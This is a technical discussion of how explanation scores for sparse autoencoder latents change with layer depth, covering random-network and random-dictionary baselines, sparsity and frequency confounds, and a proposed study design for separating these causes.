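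Latents like this one most clearly distinguish the trained model from the randomised versions. In the randomised versions, the more distinct tokens a latent activates on, the worse its explanation tends to score. The correlation is weaker in the trained model, which also has latents with high entropy and high scores. High entropy combined with a high score is better evidence of a learned concept than high entropy alone, because a latent that activates on ten unrelated tokens can have the same entropy as one that activates on ten surnames.

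### Why random networks have describable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest that the latents in random networks may come from the text itself. Suppose a vector x is a sparse combination z of many features, with directions in the columns of a matrix D, plus noise ε. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz + ε) = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying by a random matrix W changes the directions of the sparse features from D to WD, but not which features are active. Since each word keeps the same embedding, a dictionary trained on the output can still learn a direction for "trainers" or "papers", and an explainer can describe it.

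Random networks may also produce outputs that look sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random MLP and found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the outputs better than the inputs at the same level of sparsity. They don't claim to know which mechanism matters more in transformers.

Heap and colleagues tested only Pythia models, and they don't argue that dictionaries fail to find learned features. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models.

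### Random explanations and random dictionaries

A trained network can also provide a control if some other part of the pipeline is random. Paulo and colleagues report two such baselines for Gemma 2 9B. The brackets give the range containing the middle half of the latents.

| What was scored | Fuzzing | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random explanations | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Latents of a randomly initialised dictionary | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
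| Latents of the trained dictionary | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |

The spread of scores for random explanations helps in judging individual latents. If the scorer guessed on 200 passages, the middle half of the scores would lie between about 0.48 and 0.52. The actual middle half is more than twice as wide, presumably because some random explanations happen to fit a latent's texts and others fit the inactive ones. A quarter of random explanations have fuzzing scores of at least 0.57, so these scores can't distinguish the layer 0 latents that scored 0.56 and 0.57 from latents with the wrong explanation.

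A random dictionary on a trained network scores only slightly above chance, whereas a trained dictionary on a random network can score about as well as one on a trained network. The studies used different models, but together they suggest that these scores depend much more on training the dictionary than on training the network. A poorly trained dictionary could therefore substantially lower a layer's scores.

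In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed up this work by randomizing only part of a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. They froze one of these at its random starting values and trained the other. In a milder version, called soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

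Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents from each dictionary, using 50 activating and 50 random passages per latent. At an L0 of 160, the soft-frozen dictionary averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. They conclude that high scores don't establish that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

The soft-frozen dictionary is less random than it may sound. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to take the form

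d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. In Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A learned component of 0.6 is very large by comparison. The encoder is also free to learn which texts activate each latent, and those texts are all that the explainer and scorer see. The frozen encoder is a stricter control for explanation scores, and it lowered them much more.

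None of these random-dictionary baselines gives explanation scores layer by layer, but a depth profile needs a baseline at each layer because the baseline scores could also vary with depth. For example, if activations in late layers vary mostly along a few directions, many random latents there would respond to the same texts, and their scores could be higher or lower than in early layers.

### Sparsity from one layer to the next

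Comparing a trained network with an untrained one doesn't identify a measurement problem that both can share. To identify it, researchers have to match the layers on the properties that might affect the scores. Matching on one property may not be enough. For example, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average explanation score of 0.866 for neurons in a model that keeps only the largest activations, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction error. The ordinary model was also narrower, but a second ordinary model with the same width as the sparse model scored 0.667, so width accounts for little of the difference.

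In the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with 131,000 latents, L0 changes abruptly between some neighbouring layers. Dividing L0 by the number of latents m gives the average frequency of a latent:

f̄ = L0 / m

The table applies this formula to a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Layer | L0 | Average activations per latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 2,300 |
| 6 | 66 | 5,000 |
| 13 | 30 | 2,300 |
| 14 | 56 | 4,300 |
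| 23 | 32 | 2,400 |
| 24 | 55 | 4,200 |
| 30 | 32 | 2,400 |
| 31 | 52 | 4,000 |

The average latent in layer 14 is active almost twice as often as the average latent in layer 13. A study that sampled only layers 13 and 24 would compare different sparsities as well as different depths.

Less sparse dictionaries can have lower scores, depending on how they are trained. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) found that detection scores for two common designs tended to be lower at an L0 of 128 than at 32. A third design, trained to work at every L0 up to 128, scored almost the same at both settings.

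Differences in L0 probably don't explain the Gemma profile. Layer 0 has one of the sparsest dictionaries, which should raise its scores if sparsity matters, yet the first layers have the lowest scores. After those layers, scores stay roughly constant while L0 jumps between about 30 and 55. These jumps may still affect scores by amounts too small to detect with 300 latents per layer.

A set of smaller dictionaries for the same model, with 16,000 latents per layer, allows a cleaner comparison because L0 stays between 32 and 39 from layer 11 to layer 40. L0 varies more in the MLP dictionaries of that size, where it is 73 at layer 23, 32 at layer 24 and 72 at layer 25.

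Equal L0 doesn't guarantee that the sampled latents are active equally often. Suppose one dictionary has 20 dense latents, each active on half of all tokens. Together they add 10 to its L0. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, a random sample of 300 would usually contain none of them. Two layers could then differ by 10 in L0 even though their sampled latents are active equally often, or have the same L0 even though their sampled latents differ in frequency.

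### Latents missing from the sample

The Gemma 2 9B profile leaves out latents that rarely activate, which make up 30% of an average layer. That share fell to 15% when Paulo and colleagues used the Pile, a text collection closer to the dictionaries' training data. With the 16,000-latent dictionaries, only about 10% of latents were this rare on the original text. The share of excluded latents therefore depends on the text and the dictionary size as well as the network.

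Suppose that a share s of a layer's latents is missing and that the others average m on detection. If every missing latent would score between 0.5 and 1, the layer's full average lies between

(1 − s)m + 0.5s and (1 − s)m + s

With a missing share of s = 0.3 and a published average of m = 0.74, the average over the whole dictionary could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.82. Two layers with the same published average could therefore differ by more than most of the depth trends under discussion. Paulo and colleagues report the missing share only as an average over layers. If it varies with depth, the profile describes a larger share of the dictionary at some layers than at others.

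Korznikov and colleagues avoid most of this problem. They exclude latents that activate on fewer than one token in a million, which removes only 0.1% of the latents in the fully trained dictionary and 1% in the one with a frozen encoder. But a dictionary can also omit rare features, and we can't measure how describable those are by sampling its latents. In an artificial dataset with 3,200 known features, three of four dictionary designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and those were almost all among the most common.

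### Reconstruction error and repeated training

Heap and colleagues also found that reconstruction errors tended to fall with depth in the trained and randomised Pythia models and to rise in the noise control. In the smaller models, explanation scores fell with depth even as reconstruction improved. This counts against the idea that dictionaries for later layers score worse because they reconstruct activations worse.

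Insufficient dictionary training can produce a depth trend by itself. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Heap and colleagues trained some dictionaries on only 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion. Explanation scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and then declined sharply with depth, although the standard dictionaries had shown no overall decline. The network and scoring method were the same, so the amount of training caused the difference. If late layers need more training data than early ones, training every dictionary on the same number of tokens could create a false decline.

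Poor reconstruction doesn't always have this effect. Much smaller dictionaries for the same model, with only four active latents per token, had clearly worse reconstruction but similar explanation scores. Matching layers on reconstruction error alone could therefore miss the relevant difference. A better check is to continue training each dictionary and see whether its scores change.

Training on the same data can produce many different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared.

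The overlap was almost constant across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. Latents that recurred in more dictionaries also had higher detection scores on average. If both patterns hold in Gemma 2 9B, its first layers may score badly partly because more of their latents depend on the starting weights. But then its last layer should also score badly, and Paulo and colleagues report no drop there.

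The most frequent latents appeared in all nine of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries and the rarest appeared in only one, but between these extremes, latents with closer matches tended to be less frequent. Selecting latents by frequency would therefore also change how many of them a newly trained dictionary would reproduce.

### Rare and frequent latents

If latents activate more often in some layers than in others, scores can show a depth trend even if depth itself has no effect. For example, if rare latents score 0.80 and frequent latents score 0.60 in each of two hypothetical layers, the layer with a larger share of rare latents will have the higher average score.

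| | Early layer | Late layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of rare latents | 80% | 30% |
| Score of rare latents | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Score of frequent latents | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average score | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Rare latents are equally easy to explain in both layers, and the same is true of frequent latents. The 0.10 difference between the averages comes entirely from the layers' different proportions of rare and frequent latents. If researchers weighted the two groups equally, both layers would average 0.70.

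The same approach can divide a real difference into two parts. Let w be the share of latents in frequency band b and s their average score, with subscripts for the early (E) and late (L) layers. Then

S_E − S_L = Σ_b (w_Eb − w_Lb)·s̄_b + Σ_b w̄_b·(s_Eb − s_Lb)

where s̄_b and w̄_b are averages over the two layers. The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the difference between latents of similar frequency. If late latents in the example also scored 0.05 lower in both bands, the total difference would be 0.15, of which 0.10 would come from the mix and 0.05 from the lower scores.

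The mix of frequent and rare latents can change across layers because of how the dictionaries were built. Their designers choose L0, directly or through a sparsity penalty, and that choice affects how often latents activate. A change that comes from this choice is a measurement problem, because it isn't evidence about the network. But late layers might also represent broader concepts that apply to more text. Matching on frequency would then remove part of the difference researchers want to measure, so they should report both the ordinary average and the matched one.

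*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows how much the definition of "rare" can matter. The study used 21 layers of Boltz-1, a protein structure prediction model, to test whether latents that recur across separately trained dictionaries are more likely to match known biological concepts. The layers differ in how often their latents activate, so a frequency band defined over all layers together contains more latents from some layers than from others.

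With frequency percentiles calculated over all layers, selecting recurring latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles raised the share of matches by a factor of 1.97. With percentiles calculated within each layer, the factor was 1.72. Above the 60th percentile, selection showed no clear benefit when percentiles were calculated over all layers, but when they were calculated within layers, it raised the share by a factor of about 1.45 up to the 80th percentile.

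Matching can also limit a comparison to an unrepresentative set of latents. Jedryszek and Crook first compared the most and least recurrent latents after matching them on frequency, and found no difference. Matching had limited both groups to a high-frequency range where almost no latents were clearly interpretable, which left little room for a difference. A comparison between layers could fail in the same way if their frequencies overlap only among very common latents.

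### A design that separates the causes

A study could separate these causes by scoring every layer of one trained model and of a re-randomised copy with the same overall weight scales. Each layer would need several dictionaries with the same size and L0, trained until more data no longer changed their scores. TopK dictionaries make L0 easy to fix. The researchers would then sample latents from frequency bands that are well populated in every layer, and report the share of latents that fall outside those bands or are too rare to score.

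Researchers testing for a depth trend should give each latent a single explanation and score it by detection, fuzzing and simulation on the same passages. Scorers can rank the same latents differently, so using separate samples for each scorer would add noise to the comparison. The explainer should also have the same number of attempts for every latent, since repeated refinement can narrow the difference between layers.

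Each test should include both random inactive passages and hard ones that contain the same words in other contexts, because the choice can change the score substantially. In Jedryszek and Crook's experiments, a judge saw four protein fragments that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and had to find the odd one out. When the odd fragment highlighted the same amino acid as the others, accuracy was 15.3%, below the 20% expected from guessing. On other trials for the same latents, it was 34.6%. The judge relied largely on the amino acid rather than its context.

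The highlighting itself could also reveal the answer. With randomly placed highlights in the odd fragment, a rule that used only highlight positions would find that fragment 80.4% of the time. Using a real pattern of highlights from the same latent reduced this to 20.4%. A depth study should run a similar check at each layer, because such clues could be stronger at some depths.

A latent that activates on every occurrence of a word, such as "papers", has no hard negatives of this kind, because every passage containing the word activates it. Such latents are probably more common in early layers and in random networks, so excluding them would bias the comparison. For these latents, researchers could instead use passages containing words with similar spellings or meanings, and report how many latents needed this substitute.

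The sample must be large enough to compare trends as well as averages. If scores vary as much as they do in Gemma 2 9B, about 500 latents per layer would give a 95% margin of error of 0.02 for the difference between two layers. Comparing that difference with the same difference in the random network involves four averages, so it takes about 1,000 latents per layer to get the same precision. With 100 latents per dictionary, as in Heap and colleagues' study, the margin for this comparison would be about 0.06. The confidence intervals should also account for variation between dictionaries trained from different starting weights, which sampling more latents from one dictionary doesn't capture.

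The possible results would favour different explanations:

| Result | Explanation it would favour |
| --- | --- |
| Scores fall only before matching on frequency | A changing mix of rare and frequent latents |
| Scores fall in undertrained dictionaries but not in fully trained ones | Too little dictionary training in late layers |
| Scores fall under simulation but not under detection or fuzzing | Greater difficulty predicting exact activations |
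| Scores fall with hard negatives but not with random ones | Explanations of late latents that leave out context |
| Scores fall equally in the random network | The architecture or the measurement, unless token entropy points to different causes |
| Scores fall only in the trained network, under every scorer and after matching | Learned features that are harder to describe in late layers |

Several of these results could occur together. For example, matching might halve a decline, and the remaining decline might appear only in the trained network. The sizes of the changes would then matter more than whether any single test removed the trend completely.
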